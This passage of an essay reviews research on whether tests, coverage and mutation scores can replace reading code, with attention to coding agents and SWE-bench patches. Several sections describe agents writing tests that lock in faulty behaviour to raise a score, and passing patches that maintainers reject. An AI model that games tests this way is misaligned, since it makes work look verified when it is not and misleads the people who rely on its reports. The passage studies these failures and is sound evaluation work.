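The most direct evidence comes from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026). In this study, 11 language models from 2025 wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each of which had once contained a real fault. Every model wrote tests for the faulty version and, separately, for the corrected one. A suite counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty version.

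When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage or mutation scores also detected more faults, with a correlation of 0.86 for each measure. Holding the number of tests constant changed little. But these correlations rest on only 13 data points, one for each model and setting. Among suites by the same model, the correlations were weak, so a team that uses one agent for everything would learn little from one of its suites scoring higher than another.

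When the models worked from faulty code, coverage was a poor guide in every comparison. One faulty method was meant to compare two pieces of text, but returned "not equal" when the same letters were stored in two different types of object. A model given this code wrote a test requiring "not equal", but wrote one requiring "equal" when given the corrected code. Both tests execute the method, and each passes on the code it was written from.

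Zhao and colleagues did not compute mutation scores for the faulty code, because mutation testing needs a suite that passes before the mutations begin. Any test that exposed the fault would fail at that point and have to be excluded. An agent that tries to raise the score anyway may add a test that preserves the fault. In the faulty delivery function, the faulty line is `weight < 2`. The tool changes it to `weight <= 2`, which happens to be the shop's real rule, and reports that this mutant survives. The agent responds by adding a test with a 2 kg parcel, but the oracle problem remains because the mutant doesn't establish the correct fee. If the agent takes the expected fee from the code, the test expects 9, passes, kills the mutant and will fail if someone later corrects the overcharge. If it takes the fee from the shop's rules, the test expects 5 and fails, which exposes the mistake.

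The models in the study received the code and its surroundings, but no description of what the code was meant to do. Zhao and colleagues cite other research in which documentation helped models infer the intended result from faulty code, and newer models may do this better. Even so, a team could not tell from the scores whether a model had inferred the intended result correctly.

High scores therefore justify less reading only in some situations. If somebody has established that the delivery function is correct, a suite that kills all its mutants will probably catch the error if an agent breaks the function next month. That justifies skimming later changes that are supposed to leave the fees alone, but not accepting the first version, or a change that adds a new rule, without reading it. A score also doesn't translate into a failure rate. Unlike a test of three thousand random orders with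 a correct oracle, a mutation score of 90 percent doesn't put a limit on the share of wrong fees.

### Coverage in aviation software

The aviation standard DO-178B required full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical aircraft software, and the current edition, DO-178C, still does. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubted that MC/DC was worth the expense, because in their data the stricter kinds of coverage added almost no information to the simpler ones. Zhao and colleagues disagree, at least for tests written by language models, because different kinds of coverage gave noticeably different results in their study.

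The argument concerns coverage as a score, but DO-178C uses coverage to find problems in the tests, requirements or code. Engineers derive the tests from the written requirements, then measure which code the tests execute. If some code has not run, they have to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for and should be removed. Adding a test merely to execute the code would hide the reason it had not run.

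Under these rules, engineers would discover the forgotten island surcharge when the test for that requirement failed because the program charged the ordinary fee. Coverage would not help them find the omission, whether or not anyone had written the requirement down. DO-178C also requires engineers to verify the requirements, design and source code through reviews and analyses, even when coverage is complete.

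## Experiments that compare reading code with testing it

Aviation engineers have to review code as well as test it, but most other teams can choose to do only one. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied what teams lose by giving up the other. They give programmers faulty programs, tell them to look for the faults by reading or by testing, and count the faults they find.

### Basili and Selby's experiment

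*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) reported an experiment that several other researchers later copied. The participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals who developed ground support software for satellites and had an average of ten years' experience.

The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a database of references. They contained 34 faults. At least 19 were mistakes that the original programmers had made, and Basili and Selby planted some of the rest. Each participant worked on three of the programs, using a different technique on each:

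- In code reading, participants worked out what each small block of code did, combined these descriptions until they had one for the whole program, and compared it with the specification. They could not run the program.
- In functional testing, participants could run the program but not see its code. They used the specification to choose inputs, including values at the boundaries between cases.
- In structural testing, participants read the code and wrote tests until they had executed every statement, or nearly every one. Only then did they get the specification, so that they could judge the outputs.

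The average participant found this many faults per program:

| Group | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |

The professionals did best by reading, even though the code had no comments. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. This surprised them, because they mostly used functional testing at work and thought it was the most effective technique. In the larger student group, reading and functional testing did about equally well and structural testing did worse. In the smaller group, the differences were not statistically significant. Perhaps experience helps more with reading than with testing, but the professionals also worked in a different programming language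 and on a slightly different set of programs.

The techniques differed more in the kinds of fault they found. Across all three groups, participants found these shares:

| Kind of fault | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Missing code | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| All faults | 54% | 55% | 41% |

An interface fault is a wrong assumption in one part of a program about something outside that part. For example, the database program used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input, so it ignored a real record with that key and every record after it. A tester would have to think of trying "ZZZ", but a reader can see it in the code. A control fault sends the program down the wrong branch. For example, the delivery function charges for an order of exactly 50, which is the kind of boundary that functional testers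 deliberately look for.

Structural testing was poor at finding faults caused by missing code, presumably because its tests were based on the code that was there. The functional and structural testers executed 97 percent of the statements on average, and their coverage did not correlate with the number of faults they found.

Testers could miss a fault by never trying an input that exposed it, or by trying one and not noticing that the output was wrong. The professionals chose inputs that made 62 percent of a program's faults visible in the output, but they noticed only 70 percent of those. Their averages imply that they found about 60 percent of the faults by reading, so testing would have roughly caught up with reading if a computer had flagged every wrong output. This is a good argument for automated tests, provided that they check for the correct output.

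After each session, the professionals estimated what percentage of the faults they had found. Their average estimate was 75 percent, but the true figure was 50 percent. The readers' estimates correlated strongly with their actual results (0.79), while the functional testers' estimates showed no correlation. The functional testers in this experiment therefore had little idea how much was still wrong, which left them poorly placed to decide whether to accept a program.

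### Earlier experiments and replications

Two earlier experiments had been less favourable to reading. *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes one that Hetzel ran in 1976 with 39 students and professionals, who did worse by reading than by testing. Basili and Selby attribute the contradiction to a different method of reading, but Hetzel's readers also described the smallest blocks first and combined the descriptions, so the methods sound very similar. Experience may explain more, since Hetzel's participants averaged just over three years of programming and had not practised the techniques beforehand.

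Glenford Myers compared testing with reading code in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978). Fifty-nine experienced professionals looked for 15 faults in a program of 63 statements. Some tested it on their own, with or without seeing the code, and others read it in teams of three. The techniques found similar numbers of faults, but team reading took the most working time per fault. According to Lott and Rombach, participants found a third of the faults on average. Pairs who tested separately and then pooled their findings did best.

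Kamsties and Lott repeated Basili and Selby's experiment twice, using small C programs in a university course, and added a step in which participants located each fault in the code. Roper, Wood and Miller repeated the experiment with 47 students in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* and found the three techniques broadly similar in effectiveness on their own and much more effective in combination. Juristo and Vegas reused Kamsties and Lott's materials in *Functional testing, structural testing, and code reading*, which looks at the types of fault each technique detects.

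These experiments did not settle which technique is better. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues compared 12 studies of inspection and testing in *What do we know about defect detection methods* (2006) and called the results somewhat inconclusive. They still recommended testing for code and inspection for requirements and designs.

The case for combining reading and testing is firmer. In Basili and Selby's experiment, readers missed 46 percent of the faults and functional testers missed 45 percent. If the misses were unrelated, a reader and a tester working on the same program would both miss about 21 percent of the faults (0.46 × 0.45) and together find about 79 percent. The real gain could be smaller because some faults are hard for everybody, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs, or larger because the two techniques are good at different kinds of fault.

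Some of that gain comes from having a second person. Myers's best results came from two testers and involved no team reading, so a second, independent set of tests could also give a team more than one chance to catch a fault.

### What reviewers find in code that already works

These experiments counted only faults that change what a program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, counted everything reviewers objected to. They studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 23 reviews by students. In both settings, programmers had already tested their own code, though at the company this meant only a quick, informal check that the features worked.

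Excluding false alarms, 77 percent of the company's findings and 85 percent of the students' had no effect on the program's behaviour and instead concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which classified over 1,400 changes made during reviews in two projects, found a similar ratio of 75 to 25. Bacchelli and Bird's reviewers at Microsoft also tended to raise more issues of this kind than issues that affected behaviour.

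At the company, about a tenth of the findings about ease of change concerned layout, such as indentation, and automatic formatting tools can correct nearly all of that. Roughly a third concerned names, comments and other documentation. The remaining 55 percent concerned structure, such as functions that belonged in another part of the program, code that never ran, and places that needed a completely different solution.

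Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same thing but differed in structure. Programmers took 28 percent longer to add features to the system with the worse structure and 36 percent longer to fix errors in it. A team that replaces review with tests gives up most of what its reviewers used to find, and the effect appears only when somebody next works on the code.

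Tools other than tests can take over part of this work. The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* quotes a study of seven open-source projects that sorted review findings into 116 types and concluded that software could accurately detect 38 percent of the defects. Such software can report an unused variable or a badly formatted line, but it is less likely to detect that the agent has written a function for working out delivery fees when the shop already has one.

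The reviews also found faults that the quick checks had missed. About a fifth of the company's findings, or at least eight per review, affected behaviour. The true number may be a little lower, because Mäntylä and Lassenius counted doubtful cases as faults in behaviour. A thorough test suite would probably have left fewer of these faults for the reviewers to find.

### Agents' code and large changes

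The experiments provide limited evidence about code from agents, because the programs were tiny and written by people. Basili and Selby's professionals also spent 2.75 hours on each program, had a clear specification, and knew they were there to find faults. A reviewer with a queue of pull requests is usually more rushed and half expects each change to be fine. The evaluation organisation METR has asked maintainers to judge agents' patches that had passed the tests, which is closer to the situation of teams that use agents.

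Basili and Selby's testers also designed their tests after the program was finished, so the tests were in effect held out. A functional tester or a reader would immediately catch the delivery program that was only a table of three answers. The experiments therefore compare reading with testing by another person, and are much weaker evidence about a suite that the agent wrote itself or ran repeatedly while it worked.

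A defender of tests could reply that the comparison also makes reading look better than it is in practice, because nobody reads a large change as slowly as these participants read. The professionals' three programs averaged 227 lines, and they read about 80 lines an hour. At that speed, the largest changes at the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, which were up to 5,000 lines long, would take about 60 hours. Most of the company's review meetings lasted between 30 and 90 minutes, although reviewers also read the code beforehand.

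Other estimates allow for faster reading, but still too slow to make a careful review of 5,000 lines practical. The blog Entropic Thoughts, citing the 2010 book *Making Software*, reports that reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of the day, provided that they read fewer than about 50 lines in those ten minutes. At that pace, a reviewer working one hour a day would need 17 days to read 5,000 lines, so in practice the reviewer will skim.

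This objection seems right about finding faults. The experiments did not measure skimming, but careful readers missed nearly half the faults in short programs, and someone hurrying through a long program is unlikely to do better. A good set of tests written by someone else would probably catch more.

The objection is weaker for problems that make code hard to change, because ordinary tests detect none of them and even a quick look may reveal a misleading name or a duplicated function. However, skimming probably misses the more valuable findings. At the company, reviewers who knew the system sometimes saw that a change needed a new class (a self-contained unit of code) to keep the program easy to extend. The students, who worked on a small exercise, never raised such a point.

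Reviewers can also read part of a change carefully and leave the rest to tests. A reviewer can read about 80 to 300 lines this way in an hour. Basili and Selby found that readers caught 50% more interface faults than functional testers did, which suggests spending that hour on code that connects parts of the program, such as the code that passes the order's value to the delivery function. If that code passes the value from before the discount instead of after it, tests that run the delivery function on its own will still pass.

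## Writing tests first: trials with programmers and with coding agents

In test-driven development (TDD), programmers write tests before the code, whereas Basili and Selby's testers designed theirs for programs that already existed. A programmer writes a small test for something the program cannot do yet, runs it and sees it fail. She then writes just enough code to make it pass, runs the rest of the suite to check that nothing else has broken, tidies the code and runs the suite again. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) reports that the usual advice is to keep each cycle to about five minutes, and to ten at most.

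Seeing the test fail shows that it can fail. Advocates claim much more for writing tests first. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reports their claims that it stops programmers from building more than they need, makes them think about the design early and reduces their stress about mistakes. The result should be simpler programs with very few defects. *What Do We (Really) Know about Test-Driven Development?* (Karac and Turhan, 2018) quotes Kent Beck, the best-known advocate, who conceded in 2003 that no study had categorically shown TDD to be better than the alternatives, but considered the anecdotal evidence overwhelming.

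### The record with programmers

The most impressive results come from case studies of one team at IBM and three at Microsoft, published in 2008 by Nachiappan Nagappan and three colleagues. InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009) explains that each study compared a team that used TDD with another team that worked on the same product, in the same language and under the same senior manager. None of the teams knew during development that they would be studied. The TDD teams had 40 to 90 percent fewer defects per thousand lines of code before release. The figures for each team in Kelly's *study on benefits of tdd* work out at reductions of 39 percent for IBM's device drivers, 62 percent for Windows, 76 percent for MSN and 91 percent for Visual Studio. Managers estimated that TDD had added 15 to 35 percent to initial development time, although the teams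 thought that lower maintenance costs made up for this.

An IBM group had similar success. In *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, Maximilien and Williams report about half as many defects as in a comparable earlier system. The programmers of the earlier system had done only ad hoc unit testing, so the improvement may have come from testing more thoroughly rather than from writing the tests first.

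The benefit looks smaller when the studies are pooled. Rafique and Misic's *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity* (2013) combined 27 studies and found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. The quality gain and the productivity loss were both much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones. The quality gain was also larger for larger tasks.

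Fucci and colleagues tried to find out which part of TDD was responsible. They ran week-long workshops at two companies and recorded how 39 professionals worked, collecting 82 records of a person completing a task. For each record, they measured how long the cycles were, how much their length varied, how often the test came before the code, and how much effort went into refactoring, the tidying step. They judged quality by running their own acceptance tests on the features each participant had attempted.

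Whether participants wrote the test or the code first made no important difference, but shorter cycles were associated with better results. Quality was about 14 percentage points higher with the average cycle of eight minutes than with the longest cycles of about 50 minutes. More refactoring was associated with lower quality, perhaps because participants added new, untested features while refactoring. The study did not assign cycle lengths, as a controlled experiment would, so the better results with shorter cycles may simply reflect that good programmers work in shorter steps. Over 85 percent of the variation in results remained unexplained.

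Santos and colleagues ran 12 controlled experiments on test-driven development (TDD), in which programmers write tests before the code, with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. Participants did slightly better when they wrote the tests after the code, still working in short cycles, but the difference was not statistically significant. TDD lowered the professionals' results more than the students'.

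Much of the disagreement with the case studies probably arises because the studies compared TDD with different processes. Santos and colleagues list 36 earlier studies, with results ranging from 39 percent worse to 267 percent better. Twenty-nine of them compared TDD with a waterfall process, in which testing follows all the coding, and only five compared it with writing tests after the code in short cycles. Karac and Turhan note that some comparison groups had no tests at all. A team that moves from such a process to TDD gets more tests, smaller steps and a new order of work at the same time, and the case studies cannot separate the effects of these changes.

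The experiments have the opposite weakness. Their participants were new to TDD and worked on small exercises for a few days, so the experiments could not have shown any benefit that takes months of practice or a large program to appear. It is also unclear how many people who say they use TDD actually do. Karac and Turhan cite a study that monitored 416 developers for more than 24,000 hours and found that they followed TDD in only 12 percent of the projects where they claimed to use it. Another study they cite found that even developers who wrote the test first had usually thought about the code before writing the test. The industrial teams most likely gained from having many tests and working in small steps, and little from writing the tests first.

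Everyone in the workshops studied by Fucci and colleagues received complete requirements that did not change. They point out that when requirements are unclear, writing the test first can help people discover missing ones and correct mistaken ones, and that their study could not have detected this. This limitation matters more for agents than it did for the participants, because someone who describes a task to an agent in two sentences has usually left several requirements unclear.

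### A test as a request that an agent can run

An agent can use a test written before the code to learn what somebody wants and to check its own progress without asking anyone. Turnbull's idea that tests are becoming the source code depends on this. TDD also becomes less work for the person, who writes only the test while the agent does the rest.

Suppose the shop now wants to charge 4 extra for delivery to islands. One cycle could go like this:

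1. A developer writes `assert delivery_fee(2, 20, island=True) == 9`. She takes the 9 from the shop's price list: 5 for a parcel of up to 2 kg, plus 4.
2. The agent runs the test, which fails because the function does not yet know about islands.
3. The agent edits the function until the new test and the five old ones pass. It may not edit the tests.
4. The agent tidies the code and runs all six tests again.
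5. The developer considers whether the test covers everything she meant.

The agent might produce this:

```
def delivery_fee(weight, order, island=False):
    extra = 4 if island else 0
    if order >= 50:
        return extra
    if weight <= 2:
        return 5 + extra
    return 9 + extra
```

An islander with an order worth 60 pays 4. If the third line of the body returned 0 instead, all six tests would still pass, and the islander would pay nothing. The price list doesn't specify whether free shipping on orders of 50 or more also covers the surcharge. Somebody has to notice the question at step 5, decide the answer and add a seventh test.

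If the agent writes the test at step 1, the remaining steps look the same, but the expected fee comes from the agent's reading of the request. An agent that takes the surcharge to be 4 per kilogram will expect 13 for the 2 kg parcel. Its test fails at step 2 and passes at step 4. The failure shows that the feature is missing, but it is not evidence that 13 is the correct fee.

### Asking the user about a few tests

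TiCoder, a research system from 2024, looks for questions like the one about islanders. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, have a model write several candidate programs and several tests for the same request. The system runs every test on every candidate and gives each test a score:

score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

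The two groups are the candidates that pass the test and those that fail it. If half the candidates charge islanders 4 on a large order and half charge nothing, a test of that case scores 1. If all the candidates agree, the test scores 0, and asking about it would eliminate none. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score and asks if its expected result is right. It then discards the candidates that contradict the answer, and can repeat this with another test. The user ends up with the remaining programs and the approved tests.

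Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers. Each had three short Python tasks, and in each task had to pick the correct program from five suggestions or say that none was correct. Four of the five were faulty programs that the model GPT-3.5 had written. Each participant did one task without TiCoder, one in which TiCoder proposed two tests to approve or reject, and one in which the participant had to supply the expected results. Participants succeeded in 40 percent of tasks without TiCoder, 84 percent when they approved or rejected tests, and 64 percent when they supplied the results. Only the difference between 40 and 84 percent was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with either version of TiCoder and did not take significantly longer.

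One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer in a proposed test approved it, but half of those who had to work it out themselves wrote 3. A wrong answer makes TiCoder throw away every correct program. In another task, both tests that TiCoder proposed had the wrong expected result, and everyone who judged them rejected them. People were therefore better at judging these expected results than at producing them, although Fakhoury and colleagues doubt that everyone would have rejected a proposed 3. People did far worse when they judged Daikon's rules in Staats's study.

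The setting also favoured TiCoder. Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests that would eliminate at least one faulty program, and the functions were only a few lines long. In a larger automated trial with four models, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct first suggestions by an average of about 46 percentage points. In that trial, a reference solution that always gives the right answer stood in for the user. Newer models would misinterpret fewer of these exercises, but no model can infer from the price list what islanders should pay on a large order.

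*Intent Formalization* (2026) still presents TiCoder as a low-effort way to find out what users want before accepting a model's code. It calls the 15 participants professional developers, although nine came from academia.

### Tests from people and tests from the agent

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it matters who writes the tests, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent normally receives the issue description and the project's code, and its repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests written by people.

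TDFlow splits the work among several agents. One explores the code and proposes a patch, and others investigate each failing test and report back, for up to ten rounds. None of them may change the tests. When Han and colleagues gave TDFlow the hidden tests from the start, it resolved 94.3 percent of the issues, at an average cost of $1.01. When it had to write its own tests from the description, it resolved 68.0 percent, at an average cost of $4.12. The same models wrote the patches in both cases.

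Part of that gap comes from the way the benchmark works. Han and colleagues gave TDFlow the same tests that graded its patches, so 94.3 percent is the rate at which it satisfied tests it had already seen. That figure doesn't measure how often the patches were right in cases the tests left out. The people who wrote the tests also generally knew how the issue had been fixed, whereas a developer who writes a test before the repair has less information. The percentages also exclude 45 issues that TDFlow could not run.

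Han and colleagues also checked the model's tests, counting a test as good if it failed on the original code and passed on the developers' repair. On issues where all of the model's tests were good, TDFlow resolved 93.3 percent, almost the same share as with the human tests. They conclude that it doesn't matter whether a person or a model writes a test, provided that it reproduces the fault, and that writing such tests is now the hard part.

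That seems plausible, but the issues for which a model writes only good tests are probably clearer and easier than the rest. Sorting tests this way also requires the correct repair, which nobody has yet during real work. A bad test also hinders TDFlow more than it would a person, who could notice the mistake and correct the test. TDFlow must keep trying to pass it, and Han and colleagues give this as the main reason TDFlow does worse than other leading systems when it writes its own tests.

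### Changing how many tests agents write

Most agents don't follow such a strict procedure and decide for themselves when to write tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied whether this helps. They ran six models on the same 500 issues with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple agent that works entirely through a command line. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but doesn't require it.

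| Model | Issues in which it wrote test files | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.4% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 89.2% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for three of 500 issues, and the share it resolved was within three percentage points of the best model's. The three models that most often wrote tests resolved the fewest issues. Models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that tests do harm. But within each model, test files were only slightly more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. Across all models, agents ran their tests an average of 6.5 times in failed attempts and 4.9 times in successful ones, presumably because they struggled with the harder issues.

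Many of these files were hardly tests in the usual sense. Leaving out GPT-5.2, the models wrote about 8,800 assertions and 41,000 commands that print a value. A printed value doesn't make a test fail, so the model has to act as its own test oracle by reading the value and deciding whether it is right.

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file for each issue, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. The models did not always follow these instructions, but their behaviour changed a great deal. GPT-5.2 wrote tests for 322 issues where it had written none before, and Gemini did so for 185. Kimi stopped writing them for 342 issues and DeepSeek for 376.

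| Model | Instruction | Issues resolved, before and after | Calls to the model | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +5.5% | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −2.8% | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 → 304 | −35.4% | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 → 291 | −24.5% | −32.9% | −14.0% |

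(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.)

None of the four changes in the number of resolved issues was statistically significant. The decreases in resource use for Kimi and DeepSeek were significant, as were GPT-5.2's increases. Kimi read half as much text and resolved 13 fewer issues. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged, but it resolved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had resolved. Among the issues where it wrote no tests either time, nine changed in each direction, so much of this is ordinary variation between runs.

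The study is strong evidence against telling agents to write more tests in the hope of better repairs, but weaker evidence that their tests are useless. Both models did slightly worse without tests. For DeepSeek, a rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent range for the change from a loss of about six percentage points to a gain of about two, and the range for Kimi is similar. Among the 376 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it newly resolved 29 and newly failed 49, although selecting this group afterwards exaggerates the pattern. A team might well accept a loss of two points to halve its costs, but probably not a loss of six.

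Chen and colleagues also counted only new files whose names marked them as tests. An agent that checked its work with a one-line command, or by running the project's existing suite, would count as having written no tests. GPT-5.2 may therefore have checked its work more than the counts show. The study did not examine how useful the tests are after the repair, when they could catch regressions, though a file full of print commands would catch few.

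Chen and colleagues searched for issues where tests might have mattered. They found eight that one model newly resolved when told to write tests and another model newly failed when told not to. Most were small or moderate bugs with precise conditions and a precise expected result. Eight issues are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense because the description of such a bug often contains the expected result, which the agent can copy into a test without guessing.

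This also helps reconcile the study with TDFlow, where the source of the tests made a 26-point difference. The tests that Han and colleagues supplied gave the agent information about the desired behaviour that it did not otherwise have. Tests that an agent writes itself can catch slips, such as a misspelt name or a forgotten case, but their expected results come from the same understanding as the code.

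### Tests that record the fault

An agent that writes the test after the code can also take the expected result from the code itself. It might run the faulty delivery function with a 2 kg parcel, get 9, find that plausible because 9 is one of the shop's fees, and add a test that fails if anyone corrects the overcharge.

The model that made this mistake in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had little information besides the code. Chen and colleagues' agents also had a description of the issue, but on average they wrote their first test file about 40 percent of the way through an attempt and their last at about 80 percent, so many of the later tests probably followed code that the agent had already changed. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many of the expected results were wrong.

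When TiCoder asks a model for tests, it replaces the function body with a placeholder so that the model cannot copy the code's behaviour into the tests. The model still proposed tests with wrong expectations because it misread the request. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) recommends independent sources of intent and human review where the expected result is uncertain. It also suggests comparing TiCoder's approach of asking a few targeted questions with having people approve every test, to see which catches more wrong expectations per interruption.

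The old rule of seeing the test fail first also gives some protection. When an agent repairs a fault, a test that copies the faulty behaviour will pass on the old code, which shows that it doesn't reproduce the fault. A CI service can check this without anyone reading the test, by running each new test on the code from before the change. For the overcharge on 2 kg parcels, the check would reject a test that expects the faulty charge of 9. It would accept a test that expects 5 or one that expects 6, though they can't both be correct.

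## Re-examining patches that passed the tests

Researchers measure how often tests accept bad changes by re-examining changes that passed, using better tests or readers who know the project. Researchers on automated program repair did this before coding agents existed. Their tools edited a faulty program until its tests passed, and two 2015 studies, by Qi and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, found that many of the resulting patches were wrong. There are now similar studies of coding agents, several of which start from SWE-bench.

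### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a change that a Python project merged. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain that the hidden tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and should still pass. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

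Suppose customers of the web shop report that a parcel of exactly 2 kg costs 9 instead of 5. The fail-to-pass test would require a fee of 5 for that parcel, and the pass-to-pass tests would be the older ones for other parcels. A patch could pass them all and still be bad in any of these ways:

- Its behaviour is wrong. If the agent changes `weight < 2` to `weight < 2.1`, a parcel of 2.05 kg also costs 5.
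- It damages something elsewhere. If the agent makes a shared function round the weight down, the fee may be right while the courier's label shows the wrong weight.
- The project would not accept the code. The agent might leave the faulty function in place and add a second, correct one beside it.

To check whether a patch broke other code, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human change touched, so a test of the courier's labels would probably not run. Brand and Denain cite research in which running the whole suite revealed regressions caused by some passing patches.

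The 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified were selected from a larger sample. Three people checked each issue in that sample for a clear description and suitable tests, which removed more than two thirds of the sample. Few teams have held-out tests of this quality for their own agents' code, and tests that the agent wrote itself would probably let more bad patches through.

### What maintainers accepted

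In March 2026, METR reported how four active maintainers judged 296 pull requests written by AI. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 95 come from these three projects. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 were probably failing patches that METR used for a separate check.

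The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it was at the time of the issue. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR made two decisions that favoured the agents. It removed leftover debugging files, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because it had not prompted the agents to write proper ones.

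Reviewers do not always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only about 68 percent of them. They also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and the average for the human patches was about 90 percent, so many of these rejections probably concerned final details. METR uses the 68 percent as a baseline:

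adjusted score = share of issues with an accepted patch / 0.68

A model whose patches are accepted for 34 percent of the issues therefore scores 50 percent. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of the issues, and that maintainers accepted its patches for about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40 percent of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68 percent of the human ones. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing AI patches, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

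METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because it leaves out uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some patches that their project had merged. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the real gap is smaller. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing.

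The maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's standards. Their reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also passed the tests despite problems with core functionality. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where the earlier model's patches had failed the tests, its patches passed with poor code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker in that area than Anthropic's models.

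Patches that have bugs or break other code would be a problem even if agents did all future work on the code. The complaints about quality might matter less in that case if they reflect human taste, and METR accepts that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code. But the maintainers' objections went beyond final details. Even when METR counted every patch that they considered more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, the adjusted scores were only about half the test scores.

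The comparison is unfair to agents in one respect, because each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers had no CI results, although METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests.

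The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026. METR found some sign that the gap was growing, since maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether newer models are closing the gap.

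### Different behaviour and wrong behaviour

A more direct way to look for wrong behaviour is to compare a passing patch with the human one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects their users. They had two small language models compare patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified with the human patches. Both models reported at least one difference in behaviour for 57 percent of the passing patches. About a third differed on ordinary inputs, about a third in edge cases such as empty lists, and around a fifth left out something the human patch did. For every model used in the agents, more than half of the passing patches differed in some way, and differences were more common among newer models.

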